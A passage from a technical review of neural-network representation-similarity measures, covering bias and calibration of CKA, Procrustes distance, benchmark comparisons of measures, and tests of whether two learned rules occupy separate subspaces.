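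The chance level can also change during training. With 1,000 examples, two unrelated layers with participation ratios of 400 have an average CKA of 0.40. If one layer's ratio fell to 20, the average would fall to 0.09. A change in effective dimension could therefore cause part of a drop in CKA between checkpoints.

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, used random numbers and brain recordings to demonstrate the problem. They first compared a random matrix of 1,024 examples and 1,024 columns with other random matrices of 10 to 250,000 columns. CKA rose steadily with the number of columns. A standard approximation they quote gives a rise from about 0.07 to about 0.71.

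They then compared two image classifiers with the brain activity of people viewing the same pictures, using up to 1,854 images. Shuffling the brain data so that each picture had the wrong recording barely lowered CKA for functional MRI and did not lower it at all for magnetoencephalography (MEG). Without this control, they could have reported substantial agreement between the classifiers and the MEG recordings when they had no evidence of any.

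### The debiased estimator

The derivation shows that the inflation comes from the diagonals, where each example is paired with itself. An estimator that the statistician Le Song and others published in 2007 sets the diagonals to zero and adjusts the centring to match. Writing K̃ and L̃ for the Gram matrices without their diagonals, and **1** for a column of ones,

HSIC = [tr(K̃L̃) − 2(**1**ᵀK̃L̃**1**)/(n − 2) + (**1**ᵀK̃**1**)(**1**ᵀL̃**1**)/((n − 1)(n − 2))] / (n(n − 3))

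The first term compares pairs of different examples. The other two perform the centring without using any example twice. Debiased CKA uses this estimate in both the numerator and denominator of the usual ratio and can range from −1 to 1. Murphy and colleagues found that debiased CKA was zero for random and shuffled data. With the correct pairing, it was slightly above zero for functional MRI but not for MEG.

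Shi and colleagues prove that debiased CKA averages exactly 0 over all shuffles, with a standard deviation of √(2/(n(n − 3))) for n examples. This is 0.003 for 500 examples but 0.71 for four. In the small example, the usual estimator gives 0.24 and the debiased one gives −0.93. A third estimator, listed by Cloos and colleagues, drops the diagonals after centring instead of before and gives −0.20. Four examples are far too few to draw conclusions from any of these values.

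Debiased CKA is still too low when researchers record only some of a layer's neurons, as Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) show in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*. If researchers record Q neurons from each of two layers with participation ratio D, the expected score is approximately the true one divided by 1 + (D − 1)/Q. With D = 300 and Q = 200, two perfectly aligned layers would score about 0.40. Chun and colleagues offer an estimator that also corrects for the missing neurons. The problem mostly affects brain recordings, but it also arises when researchers sample a network's neurons to save memory.

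Debiasing also does not make CKA more sensitive to weak rules. It brings the estimate closer to the value CKA would have with unlimited examples, which is 0.999 for the erased rule.

### Calibration against shuffled examples

The shuffling method that Gröger and colleagues recommend for CCA also works for CKA. It subtracts a threshold set by the shuffled scores, and in their simulations it closely matched the analytical correction for bias. Unlike that correction, it can also calibrate a quantity with no known formula, such as the highest CKA among all pairs of layers in two networks.

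The highest score across all pairs of layers needs its own correction because more pairs give more chances of a high score. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs, while two 96-layer networks have 9,216. Gröger and colleagues therefore apply the same shuffle to every layer of one network, find the highest score again, and repeat with new shuffles. In their simulations, calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum still left the result too high.

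They used this method to re-examine the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a 2024 proposal that networks trained on different kinds of data converge on a common representation as they become more capable. They compared 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model on 1,024 captioned images. The correlation between the highest linear CKA and the language model's capability was 0.86 before calibration and 0.45 after. For a score based on shared nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that as models improve, their representations increasingly match in which examples are close to one another, but found little evidence that their overall geometry converges.

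Shi and colleagues argue that the calibration may have removed the trend. The pair of layers with the highest chance level tends to set the threshold for a maximum, while the observed maximum may come from a different pair. If the highest participation ratio grows with model size, the method subtracts more from larger models. Calibration changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85 in the LLaMA-1 family, but only from 0.93 to 0.89 in the Pythia family.

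Debiased CKA was much more stable. Calibration changed its trends by at most 0.06 in all four families tested. Calibrated CKA also kept the direction of its trend with the layer fixed in advance at the middle or end of the network. The LLaMA-1 result comes from only three model sizes, so it is weak evidence about how representations change with size. But it does show that a reasonable calibration can reverse a comparison, and that it is safer to fix the layers beforehand and use debiased CKA.

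Two checkpoints of one network easily beat a shuffled baseline, because shuffling only tests whether the layers are related at all, and they clearly are. In the twelve-neuron layer, the chance level with 500 examples is about 0.02, so the calibrated score for the erased rule is still about 0.999.

### Shifted groups and single outliers

CKA can also fall sharply when every signal survives. Davari and colleagues proved a theorem about what happens when some of the examples move together. Take a centred layer, leave a fraction ρ of its examples in place, and move all the others by a distance c in one direction. As c grows, the linear CKA between the original layer and the altered one approaches

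(ρ/(1 − ρ)) · (‖m‖²/V) · √D

Here m is the average activation vector of the examples that stayed in place, V is the average squared length of all the original activation vectors, and D is the original layer's participation ratio.

After a very large move, almost all of the altered layer's variance lies between the two groups, so its Gram matrix reflects little except which group each example belongs to. CKA then depends on how strongly the original layer already separated those groups. In the small early layer, moving A and B far away from C and D gives a limit of 0.97, because the separation between those pairs was already the layer's strongest pattern. Moving A and C instead gives 0.24, and moving A and D gives 0.

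A single outlier is a special case. With 10,000 examples, a participation ratio of 100 and an outlier that started at a typical length, the limit of CKA is about 0.001, although the other 9,999 examples have not moved. By the eigenvalue formula, the outlier would need to be about 32 times as long as a typical activation vector to bring CKA down to 0.71. Davari and colleagues also needed a large displacement when they moved one image in an image classifier's activations.

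Values this extreme occur in language models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* found activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, while the largest in Llama-3-8B were only 30 to 40. If a few examples contain most of the extreme values, they could largely determine the CKA score. Shi and colleagues found that preprocessing can matter just as much. When they clipped activations before scaling each vector to length 1, larger BLOOMZ language models tended to have higher CKA with vision models, with a correlation of 0.70 between size and CKA. Without clipping, the correlation was −1.00.

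The other special case concerns two groups separated by a flat boundary. One group can move without ever getting closer to the boundary, so the same linear classifier still works equally well, with the same margin. Davari and colleagues tested this with 20,000 random points in two 1,000-dimensional cubes, moving one cube in a random direction. The arrangement within each cube did not change, but linear CKA quickly fell below 0.2 (the theorem gives a limit of about 0.11). RBF CKA also fell, except with a bandwidth of only 0.2 times the median distance.

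The test was repeated on the last hidden layer of a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. Moving the representations of one class without crossing the boundaries between classes reduced CKA almost to zero, although a single linear classifier still correctly classified over 90 per cent of the images in both versions.

The same thing can happen when a network learns something new. Suppose the rule in the twelve-neuron layer stays on neuron 11, and the silent neuron 12 gains a strong new signal with variance 10. The signal is on for half the examples and shifts them by about 6.3 along neuron 12.

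| Score against the early checkpoint | Rule moved | Rule erased | Rule intact, strong new signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 1 | 0.91 | 1 |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 0.999 | 0.30 |

CKA is much higher for the layer that lost the rule than for the layer that kept it. The layer that kept the rule scored 0.30, which correctly reflects a large change in the distances between examples but is not evidence about the rule.

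Scores based on the order of distances limit the effect of outliers. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (Soares, Gawade and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Triplet Similarity Index, the proportion of example triplets (A, B, C) in which the same one of B and C is closer to A in both layers. Its chance level is about one half, regardless of layer width or the number of examples. If 1 per cent of the examples change arbitrarily, the index can change by at most 3 percentage points.

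This guarantee is of little use when half the examples move, because the index could then change by up to 0.875. The index can also miss weak rules, which rarely affect which of two examples is closer. For the erased rule, it would still be about 0.99. The shift in the experiment with the cubes did not affect CKA with a small RBF bandwidth, but Davari and colleagues caution that this version captures only very local, possibly trivial relationships.

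### Changing CKA while keeping behaviour

The shifts above were artificial, so Davari and colleagues also tested whether training could change CKA without changing a network's outputs. They computed CKA between every pair of layers in a trained classifier, then trained it further to keep its original outputs while matching a chosen pattern of CKA scores.

With only a slight loss of accuracy, they could make CKA score the first and last layers, or all the layers, as highly similar. They could even make the plot of scores resemble simple pictures. In a wide network, they removed the block of high similarity between layers that earlier researchers had associated with large networks, again without much effect on performance. In the last hidden layer of one altered network, part of a single class had moved away from everything else. This shift was not an explicit training target, but it is the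 kind that the theorem describes.

Two language models can have low CKA between their activations and still behave alike. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) trained models to have low CKA with one another, to encourage them to learn different features. CKA between their activations fell, but CKA between the gradients of their prediction losses stayed high, and the models' outputs remained very similar. In image classifiers, by contrast, the same objective also reduced the similarity of the gradients. The study suggests that a language model needs more of its capacity for its task, which makes it harder to find a really different solution.

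These experiments show that a given CKA score does not guarantee that two networks behave similarly or differently. They do not show how often ordinary training produces misleading scores, because the researchers optimised the networks for CKA directly. Davari and colleagues acknowledge that some of the shifts they studied may never occur in many applications. They recommend particular caution with models whose training history is unknown, and suggest using several measures together. Correcting for sample size would not help, since the altered scores would stay the same with any number of examples.

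### Similarity already present in the inputs

Two networks can have a high CKA because both preserve similarities already present in their inputs. Davari and colleagues compared a network trained on correctly labelled images, one trained on random labels, and an untrained one. CKA between their early layers was fairly high, although the networks detected very different visual features. The features also differed in usefulness when tested with probes.

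Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, propose a correction. It has four steps:

1. Compute the Gram matrix of the raw inputs, K₀.
2. Find the multiple of K₀ that best fits the layer's Gram matrix K by least squares, and subtract it: K − αK₀, where α = tr(K₀K)/tr(K₀K₀).
3. The result may have negative eigenvalues, which a Gram matrix cannot have. Set them to zero and rescale.
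4. Do the same for the other layer, and compute CKA between the two corrected matrices.

To see why the subtraction helps, suppose two layers have Gram matrices that are each the sum of K₀ and a pattern specific to that layer. Treated as vectors, K₀ has length 10, and the two patterns each have length 3 and are orthogonal to K₀ and to each other. CKA is then 100/109 ≈ 0.92, although the layers share only K₀, which comes from the inputs. Subtracting K₀ leaves the two patterns, which have a cosine similarity of 0.

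Cui and colleagues compared the first layers of two networks with randomised weights. Their CKA was 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between a pretrained network and a version of it fine-tuned on similar images. After the correction, the random pair scored 0.43 and the trained pair 0.72, which is a more sensible order.

The demonstration used only 20 images, so the remaining 0.43 may not reflect real similarity. Removing the negative eigenvalues in the third step gives the corrected matrices a positive chance level again. With 20 examples, participation ratios of 8 would produce a chance level of 0.42. Researchers should therefore shuffle the examples after this correction too.

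A larger test measured how many of 50 pairs of trained networks scored significantly higher than 50 pairs of random networks. In each trained pair, one network had learned from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and the other from CIFAR-10. Averaged over the eight blocks of layers, the share was 24 per cent with ordinary CKA and 50 per cent with the corrected version. In the last four blocks, no trained pair scored significantly higher with either version. Cui and colleagues suggest that the deeper layers may really differ, because the two collections contain different classes.

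The correction assumes that input similarity contributes linearly to a layer's Gram matrix. Cui and colleagues found that adding nonlinear terms did not improve the fit. But subtracting input similarity can remove part of a learned rule. If a network has learned to recognise bright images, for example, brightness already affects the similarity between the raw inputs, so the correction would reduce the contribution of a signal that the network uses.

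CKA scores are not comparable across datasets. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* found that CKA between the same two models could vary considerably across 23 image datasets, especially when the average score was intermediate. A comparison of checkpoints should therefore use the same examples throughout, and ideally repeat the analysis with a second set. For linear CKA on a dataset the size of ImageNet, about 10,000 varied images were enough for an accurate estimate. A sample of that size could still contain so few examples of a rare rule that the model could lose the rule without affecting the score.

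## Testing the measures against known differences between networks

Much of the disagreement about these measures is about which changes a score should ignore. One way to make progress is to check whether a measure detects known differences between networks. A good measure should be sensitive, meaning it reacts to changes that affect what a network does, and specific, meaning it ignores changes that don't.

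### Matching layers between networks

Kornblith and colleagues proposed a simple test. Train two networks of the same design from different random starting weights, and compare each layer of the first with every layer of the second. The most similar layer should be the one at the same depth. They ran this test on ten 10-layer convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, leaving out the output layer. They then repeated it on ten Transformers trained to translate English into German, with 12 sublayers each. The table gives the percentage of layers that each measure matched correctly:

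| Measure | Convolutional networks | Transformers, output of each sublayer | Transformers, residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 1.4 | 94.9 | 90.9 |
| Mean squared CCA | 10.6 | 95.3 | 95.2 |
| SVCCA, mean | 9.9 | 89.5 | 75.9 |
| SVCCA, mean squared | 15.1 | 90.8 | 84.7 |
| PWCCA | 11.1 | 96.1 | 87.0 |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 86.0 | 73.6 |

Guessing at random among the nine layers of a convolutional network would pick the right one 11 per cent of the time. Most versions of CCA did about as well, and mean CCA did much worse.

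Chance correlations may explain part of this failure. If every position in the image counts as a separate neuron, the first layer has 16,384 neurons and the last convolutional layers have 2,304 each. The chance level of mean squared CCA grows with the width of the wider layer. With 50,000 images, a late layer would score about 0.33 against an unrelated first layer and 0.05 against an unrelated late one. This could make the widest layers look like the best match for every layer.

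The Transformers don't have this problem, because all their sublayers have the same width and the comparison used 75,804 words and word pieces. CCA worked well on them, and linear CKA scored lower at both positions in the table. At a third position, just before each sublayer's main computation, linear CKA scored higher, with 95.6 per cent against 87.8 for mean squared CCA. The well-known gap between 99.3 and 1.4 per cent therefore applies to one kind of network. Klabunde and colleagues survey several later layer-matching studies and find no measure that is consistently ahead.

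### The orthogonal Procrustes distance

Kornblith and colleagues mentioned another measure only in an appendix, and it did well in later tests. The orthogonal Procrustes distance is what remains of the difference between two representations after the best rotation of one onto the other. For centred activation matrices X and Y, its square is

d² = min ‖Y − XQ‖²

over all orthogonal matrices Q, where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. If one layer is narrower, columns of zeros make up the difference. The minimum has a simple formula:

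1. Expanding the square gives ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(YᵀXQ), because a rotation doesn't change the length of X. Only the last term depends on Q.
2. Write the singular value decomposition of XᵀY as UΣVᵀ. The trace is largest when Q = UVᵀ.
3. At that point, the trace equals the sum of the singular values of XᵀY.

Researchers usually rescale both matrices to length 1 first, so that

d² = 2 − 2c, where c = (sum of the singular values of XᵀY) / (‖X‖ ‖Y‖)

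The similarity c is 1 when a rotation and a uniform rescaling turn one representation into the other, and d² is then 0.

In the small two-neuron example, the singular values of XᵀY are 22.6 and 17.0, and the lengths of the two matrices are √40 and √116, so c = 39.6/68.1 ≈ 0.58 and d² ≈ 0.84. For the same pair of layers, linear CKA, which squares the singular values, was only 0.24, and mean CCA was 0.8.

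### Sensitivity and specificity in BERT

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, compared this distance with CKA and PWCCA on BERT, a 2018 language model that researchers often adapt to classify text, and on residual networks trained on images.

One test of specificity used pairs of 12-layer BERT models that differed only in random seed. By PWCCA, layer 7 of the first model was further from layer 7 of the second than from any other layer of the first. Changing the seed therefore affected the PWCCA distance more than moving several layers up or down, although models with different seeds make similar predictions. CKA could distinguish the second model's layer 7 from layers 4 and 10 of the first. The Procrustes distance could make this kind of distinction once the layers were four or five apart.

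The sensitivity test deleted a layer's principal components one after another, starting with the weakest. A deletion counted as detectable once the altered layer was further from the original than two models with different seeds were from each other. A probe was also trained on what remained, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. It was right 80 per cent of the time on the intact last layer, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

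| Measure | Last-layer components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | About 55% | 75% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | About 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA did not detect the change until only about 23 of the layer's 768 components remained and the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. This is expected, since the strongest directions dominate the CKA score. The thresholds also depend on the seed comparison, so they reflect a measure's sensitivity to a new seed as well as to deletion.

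Ding and colleagues then replaced these pass-or-fail tests with a graded one. They collected representations that varied in some respect, such as seed or depth, and took the one with the highest accuracy as a reference. For every other representation, they computed its distance from the reference and the difference in accuracy. A good measure should rank the representations in the same order by distance as by difference in accuracy, which gives a rank correlation of 1. A rank correlation of 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

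| What varies | Accuracy on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT: seed and layer | Film-review probe | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| BERT: seed and deleted components | Film-review probe | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| BERT: fine-tuning seed | Misleading word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| BERT: pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| BERT: pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
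| Residual network: seed and layer | Probe for 100 image classes | 0.49 | 0.51 | – |
| Residual network: seed | Corrupted images | 0.06 | 0.04 | – |

PWCCA has no results for images because the layers had more neurons than there were examples. The Procrustes distance rarely came first, but it was never far behind, and its average over the language tests was the highest. Ding and colleagues explain this with two layers that have the same singular vectors but different singular values. CCA gives a distance of zero between them, however much the singular values differ. The squared Procrustes distance is the sum of the squared differences between the singular values, so moderate differences affect it, and the largest values dominate it less than they dominate CKA.

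The word-overlap test comes closest to comparing rules. The models had learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and some had come to rely on the shortcut of answering yes whenever the two sentences share their words. All 100 models did about equally well on ordinary sentences, but on sentences where the shortcut fails, their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60 per cent. The researchers computed the distances only on ordinary sentences, so the scores partly reflected a difference in rules without any examples designed to reveal it.

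That success didn't extend to models that also differed in their pretraining seed. On the antonym and number tests, the correlations were low for every measure, and on the number test most were not statistically significant. Ding and colleagues suggest this could be because accuracy varied less in these tests, or because two sources of random variation are harder to account for than one.

### The ReSi benchmark

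With only three main measures and a handful of tasks, the success of the Procrustes distance could have been specific to the setting. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *ReSi*, ran a much larger comparison, with 24 measures, 14 network architectures and seven datasets of text, images and graphs (networks of linked items, such as papers that cite each other). It has six tests:

- **Accuracy:** Do networks with more different accuracies have less similar representations?
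- **Outputs:** Do networks that disagree more on individual examples have less similar representations?
- **Random labels:** Can the measure separate networks trained on correct labels from networks trained on partly or fully random ones?
- **Shortcuts:** Can it separate networks according to how reliable an artificial clue to the answer was during training?
- **Augmentation:** Can it separate networks trained with different amounts of distortion in their data?
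- **Depth:** Within one network, are nearby layers more similar than distant ones?

No measure was best in every domain. Averaged over the tests, linear CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity, which compares the nearest neighbours of each example, ranked first for images, though few researchers had used it for this purpose. Orthogonal Procrustes was consistently in the top half, while SVCCA didn't stand out in any domain.

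Two of the tests depend directly on what the networks learned. Here a score of 1 means that pairs of networks with the same kind of training always came out as more similar than pairs with different training:

| Test | Network | SVCCA | PWCCA | CKA | Procrustes | Best of all 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | BERT | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Random labels | ResNet18 (images) | 1.00 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
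| Shortcuts | BERT | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| Shortcuts | ResNet18 (images) | 0.55 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

CKA separated the image networks perfectly by their reliance on the shortcut, but did poorly on the same test with BERT, where no measure exceeded 0.64. So a measure that detects a learned shortcut in one architecture can miss one in another. Preprocessing also made a large difference. Without the rescaling to length 1, the Procrustes distance scored 0.86 instead of 0.49 on BERT's random labels.

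PWCCA did better on part of the depth test, ordering the layers of a single BERT model perfectly. In the earlier specificity test, it did poorly when comparing models with different seeds, which matters less for checkpoints of one training run. On ResNet18, however, its rank correlation with depth was only 0.11, compared with 0.87 for CKA.

Apart from the depth test, ReSi examines only the last hidden layer. The researchers also couldn't fully control what the networks learned. Two networks with the same training may solve a task differently, and a measure that correctly detects this difference would get a lower score.

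### Later benchmarks

Khandaita and Gerken (2026), in *From Layers to Networks*, extend CKA to several layers at once. They turn each layer's Gram matrix into the transition probabilities of a random walk between examples, multiply these matrices across layers, and use CKA to compare each network's product. On Ding and colleagues' hardest tests, the best older measure had a rank correlation of 0.24 for antonyms and 0.12 for numbers, and this method raised them to 0.41 and 0.20.

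On ReSi's accuracy test, the multi-layer CKA scored 0.43 for BERT, compared with 0.35 for the best older measure. For SmolLM2, a larger language model, the scores were 0.58 and 0.57. Each of these figures comes from the 45 possible pairs of ten networks, so a lead of 0.01 means little. Khandaita and Gerken also used different layers for different tests with the multi-layer CKA, but not with the single-layer measures. On ResNet18, the multi-layer CKA scored 0.17, well below ordinary CKA at 0.36.

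Other studies used easier tests. *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (2024) compared eight measures on vision networks and found that Procrustes and linear CKA were especially good at distinguishing trained from untrained networks. *Measuring the Measures* (2025) tested how well measures separate families of models and found that those with stricter rules for aligning two representations did better. It also notes that different families may converge on similar representations, so a failure to separate them isn't always an error.

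The choice of examples can matter more than the choice of measure. In *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) compared 27 representations of speech with independently measured acoustic distances between vowels. They used CKA, Procrustes and representational similarity analysis (RSA), which correlates the distances between examples in two representations. The three measures ranked the representations almost identically, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.97. Without the untrained and other control models, the correlations fell to between 0.78 and 0.91.

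They then used RSA to measure how much better trained speech models matched the vowel distances than simple sound features did. The advantage was about 0.05 on English, but it differed by an average of 0.146 between two random selections of five English vowels. Using more vowels hardly changed the average advantage. The choice of examples also affects comparisons of rules, since balancing the examples made CKA much more sensitive to the erased rule.

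### Whole-layer scores and weak rules

All these benchmarks evaluate similarity scores computed over whole layers or networks, but a rule may depend on a single direction with little variance. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe a small network trained to compute two features of its input, an easy one (a linear function) and a hard one (a highly nonlinear function). The network computed both perfectly on new inputs, but in its last hidden layer the easy feature accounted for over 50 per cent of the variance and the hard one for only about 5 per cent.

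This imbalance distorts comparisons between networks. Under RSA, the network that computed both features looked very similar to networks that computed only the easy one, and very different from networks that computed only the hard one. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), two networks that both computed whether a sum was odd or even looked less similar to each other than to a network that computed only simple linear features.

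In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) worked out how much a score falls when noise of equal variance replaces one principal component. The Procrustes similarity c falls by that component's share of the total variance, while CKA falls by the component's squared variance divided by the sum of all the squared variances. Suppose the easy feature has one direction with 50 per cent of the variance, the hard feature has another with 5 per cent, and many weak directions share the rest. Replacing the hard feature with noise would lower c to 0.95 and CKA only to about 0.99, although the network could no longer do half of its task.

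They also adjusted random data until it resembled recordings from monkeys' brains. On one dataset, CKA came close to 1 while a decoder still couldn't tell whether the animal was attending to colour or motion as well from the adjusted data as from the real recordings. No single threshold for a good score worked across datasets. A score above 0.5 on a rescaled version of the Procrustes distance could be enough for one set of recordings, while another required more than 0.8.

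The Procrustes similarity is more sensitive than CKA to the loss of a weak rule, but it has the same basic problem. In the twelve-neuron layer, the scores against the early checkpoint are:

| Score | Rule moved | Rule erased | Rule intact, strong new signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 1 | 0.91 | 1 |
| Procrustes similarity c | 1 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 0.999 | 0.30 |

Procrustes, like CKA, gives a higher score to the layer that lost the rule than to the layer that kept it and gained something else. Mean CCA ranks the two layers correctly here, but with more neurons or fewer examples it would have the same problems that made it fail the layer-matching test.

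Hayne, Jung and Carter (2024), in *Does Representation Similarity Capture Function Similarity?*, recommend evaluating similarity measures with ablation tests, which remove part of a network. To apply this to learned rules, researchers would delete the direction that carries one rule, confirm that the network no longer applies it, and record how far each similarity score falls. Ding and colleagues' deletion experiment is similar, but it removed components in order of variance and checked only one ability, so it couldn't show whether a measure would detect the loss of a particular rule.

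## Deciding whether two rules occupy separate subspaces

To show that two rules are separate, a researcher needs to measure both the angles between their subspaces and the effect of removing each subspace, since either result alone can mislead. The angles show where the rules lie in the layer, and the removals show whether the network depends on those directions.

### The procedure

1. Choose one layer of one checkpoint. Extract a subspace for each rule with the same method, and keep some examples aside for the last step.
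2. Compute all the principal angles and the projection overlap.
3. Find the chance level, ideally from random subspaces with the same covariance as the layer's activity.
4. Estimate each rule's subspace from two separate halves of its examples. If the halves disagree, a low overlap between the rules may only reflect noise.
5. Delete each subspace in turn, then a random subspace of the same size, and test both rules after every deletion.

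If deleting subspace A harms only rule A and deleting subspace B harms only rule B, the result is a double dissociation, which neuropsychologists also test for in patients with brain damage. The first result alone doesn't show that the rules occupy separate subspaces, because rule A may be more fragile, so that almost any damage affects it first. But rule A's fragility can't explain why deleting subspace B harms only rule B.

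| Overlap between the rules | Effect of the deletions | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| At chance | Each harms only its own rule | The subspaces are segregated |
| At chance | Neither harms either rule | The directions predict the rules' signals, but the network doesn't depend on them |
| At chance | Each harms both rules | The rules interact in later layers |
| Above chance | Each harms both rules | The rules share directions that the network uses |
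| Above chance | Each harms only its own rule | The rules are separable but not at right angles |

The deletion should preserve the layer's average activation, μ. *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* uses

h_new = h − P_A(h − μ)

where P_A is the projection onto A. This gives every example the same value within A. Subtracting P_A h instead would also shift the layer's baseline, which could harm both rules for reasons unrelated to their signals.

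### Why CKA between the two rules does not help

CKA requires each row of one activation matrix to correspond to a row of the other, so it is unsuitable for comparing activations collected on separate examples of each rule. If one matrix comes from arithmetic questions and the other from harmful requests, there is no correct way to pair the rows, and reordering one set would change the score.

Projecting the same examples onto both subspaces solves the pairing problem, but then CKA only measures how strongly the rules' signals correlate. If each subspace is a single direction, linear CKA is the squared correlation, r², so it can be 1 even when the directions are orthogonal.

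The opposite error is also possible, because CKA can be close to 0 when two rules lie along nearly the same direction. Suppose rule A lies along neuron 1 and rule B lies 10 degrees away, towards neuron 2. The neurons' activations, x₁ and x₂, have standard deviations of 1 and 10 and a correlation of −0.567, so their covariance is −5.67. Rule A's signal is x₁ and rule B's is 0.985x₁ + 0.174x₂, so the covariance between the two signals is 0.985 − 0.174 × 5.67 ≈ 0. With enough examples, CKA would be close to 0, although deleting either rule's direction would remove 97 per cent of the squared length of the other.

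### Recalling trained tasks and working out new ones

*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* provides one of the fullest tests, using small transformers. Every sequence came from a hidden task. In the first setting, the task was a biased die and the sequence listed its rolls. In the second, it was a Markov chain, a table of probabilities for which of six symbols follows each symbol. In the third, it was a set of six linear-regression weights linking inputs to outputs. Three "major" tasks supplied 90 per cent of the training sequences, and a pool of up to 1,024 "minor" tasks supplied the rest. The researchers then tested the networks on new tasks drawn from the same distribution.

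A network can predict the next item in two ways. It can infer which trained task produced the sequence and recall that task's probabilities, or it can use the sequence itself, for example by counting how often each symbol has followed the current one. The researchers compared each network's predictions with ideal versions of both strategies. In one set of Markov chain experiments, recall described the predictions better up to about 150 minor tasks, and counting described them better beyond that. The strategy depended on how much data each task had. When the researchers kept each minor task's share of the training data fixed, networks with up to 256 minor tasks still relied on recall.

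The vectors for the three major tasks sum to zero, so they span a plane. The researchers averaged the networks' activations over sequences from new tasks and measured how much of the average lay in this plane (the projection R²). The R² began high in every network and stayed high when there were few minor tasks, but it fell towards zero during training when there were many.

In a layer of 128 dimensions, this is weak evidence, because two random planes have an expected overlap of only 2/128 ≈ 0.016. The researchers therefore looked for the directions on which new tasks depend. In a Markov chain network with 1,024 minor tasks, they used gradient ascent to find a plane that strongly affected the loss on new tasks, without restricting where it could lie. They also fitted a probe that predicted the symbol-pair frequencies from the activations, which gave a subspace of 7 to 10 dimensions. The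 table shows how much each subspace overlapped with the plane of the major tasks:

| Layer | Plane that affects the loss | Probe subspace |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.145 | 0.912 |
| 1 | 0.079 | 0.849 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.995 |
| 3 | 0.014 | 0.837 |
| 4 | 0.015 | 0.037 |
| 5 | 0.025 | 0.083 |

Of 2,000 random planes, 95 per cent had an overlap between 0.002 and about 0.043. From layer 2 onwards, the plane that affects the loss is therefore no closer to the major tasks' plane than a random plane is. Estimation error is a minor concern, since task planes estimated from separate halves of the data had an overlap of 0.92 to 0.999.

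The probe gives the opposite result in layers 2 and 3, where its subspace contains most of the major tasks' plane. The researchers attribute this to the network also recording which major tasks a new task resembles. Symbol-pair frequencies predicted a new task's position in the plane with an R² of 0.49, compared with 0.05 for random directions outside it. A probe finds this information whether or not the network needs it to predict the next symbol. Two reasonable extraction methods can therefore give opposite results for the same layer.

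The separation developed during training. Between steps 15 and 3,000, the plane that affects the loss overlapped the major tasks' plane by 0.08 to 0.14, five to nine times the chance level. The overlap then fell to between 0.014 and 0.026 as the network learned to count. If the low overlap were due only to having 128 dimensions, it would have been at chance from the start.

For the deletion test, the researchers searched for a second subspace, on which minor tasks depend. The table shows how much each deletion increased the loss, averaged over the middle layers. A value of 100 means the network lost all the benefit it normally gets from earlier items in the sequence.

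| Setting | Task plane deleted: major tasks | Task plane deleted: new tasks | Second subspace deleted: major tasks | Second subspace deleted: new tasks | Random directions deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased dice | 211.1 | 12.1 | 4.0 | 95.8 | 2.9 |
| Markov chains | 132.0 | 13.1 | 2.1 | 99.6 | 3.0 |
| Linear regression | 83.6 | −1.0 | 3.0 | 85.4 | 1.9 |

This is a clear double dissociation in all three settings, but the researchers subtracted between 1.5 and 2.5 times the component in the subspace, whereas an ordinary deletion subtracts it once. Subtracting 2.5 times a component reverses it and makes it 1.5 times as large, so the network receives a false signal instead of none. This may be why the loss on major tasks rose by more than 100 per cent.

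The search for the second subspace also excluded the task plane and most of the directions that encode the current symbol. The table therefore cannot show that the two subspaces are naturally orthogonal. The unrestricted search is better evidence for that, but it covers only the Markov chain setting.

The dissociation did not hold in every layer. In the last layer of the Markov chain network, deleting the second subspace harmed major tasks more than new ones (about 113 per cent, against 63 per cent). The researchers had chosen the middle layers partly because the deletions worked well there. They then repeated the dice and Markov chain experiments with the same layers and three new random seeds, and found the dissociation every time.

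The researchers partly explain the separation. After a symbol, the probabilities of the six possible next symbols can vary in five dimensions, which is more than a plane can represent. The researchers prove that if new tasks vary in many more dimensions than the task plane has, a network that predicts them accurately must leave the plane, but the theorem does not require it to leave at right angles. They suggest that later layers use positions in the plane as degrees of belief in the trained tasks, so signals from new tasks would disturb recall if they overlapped with the plane.

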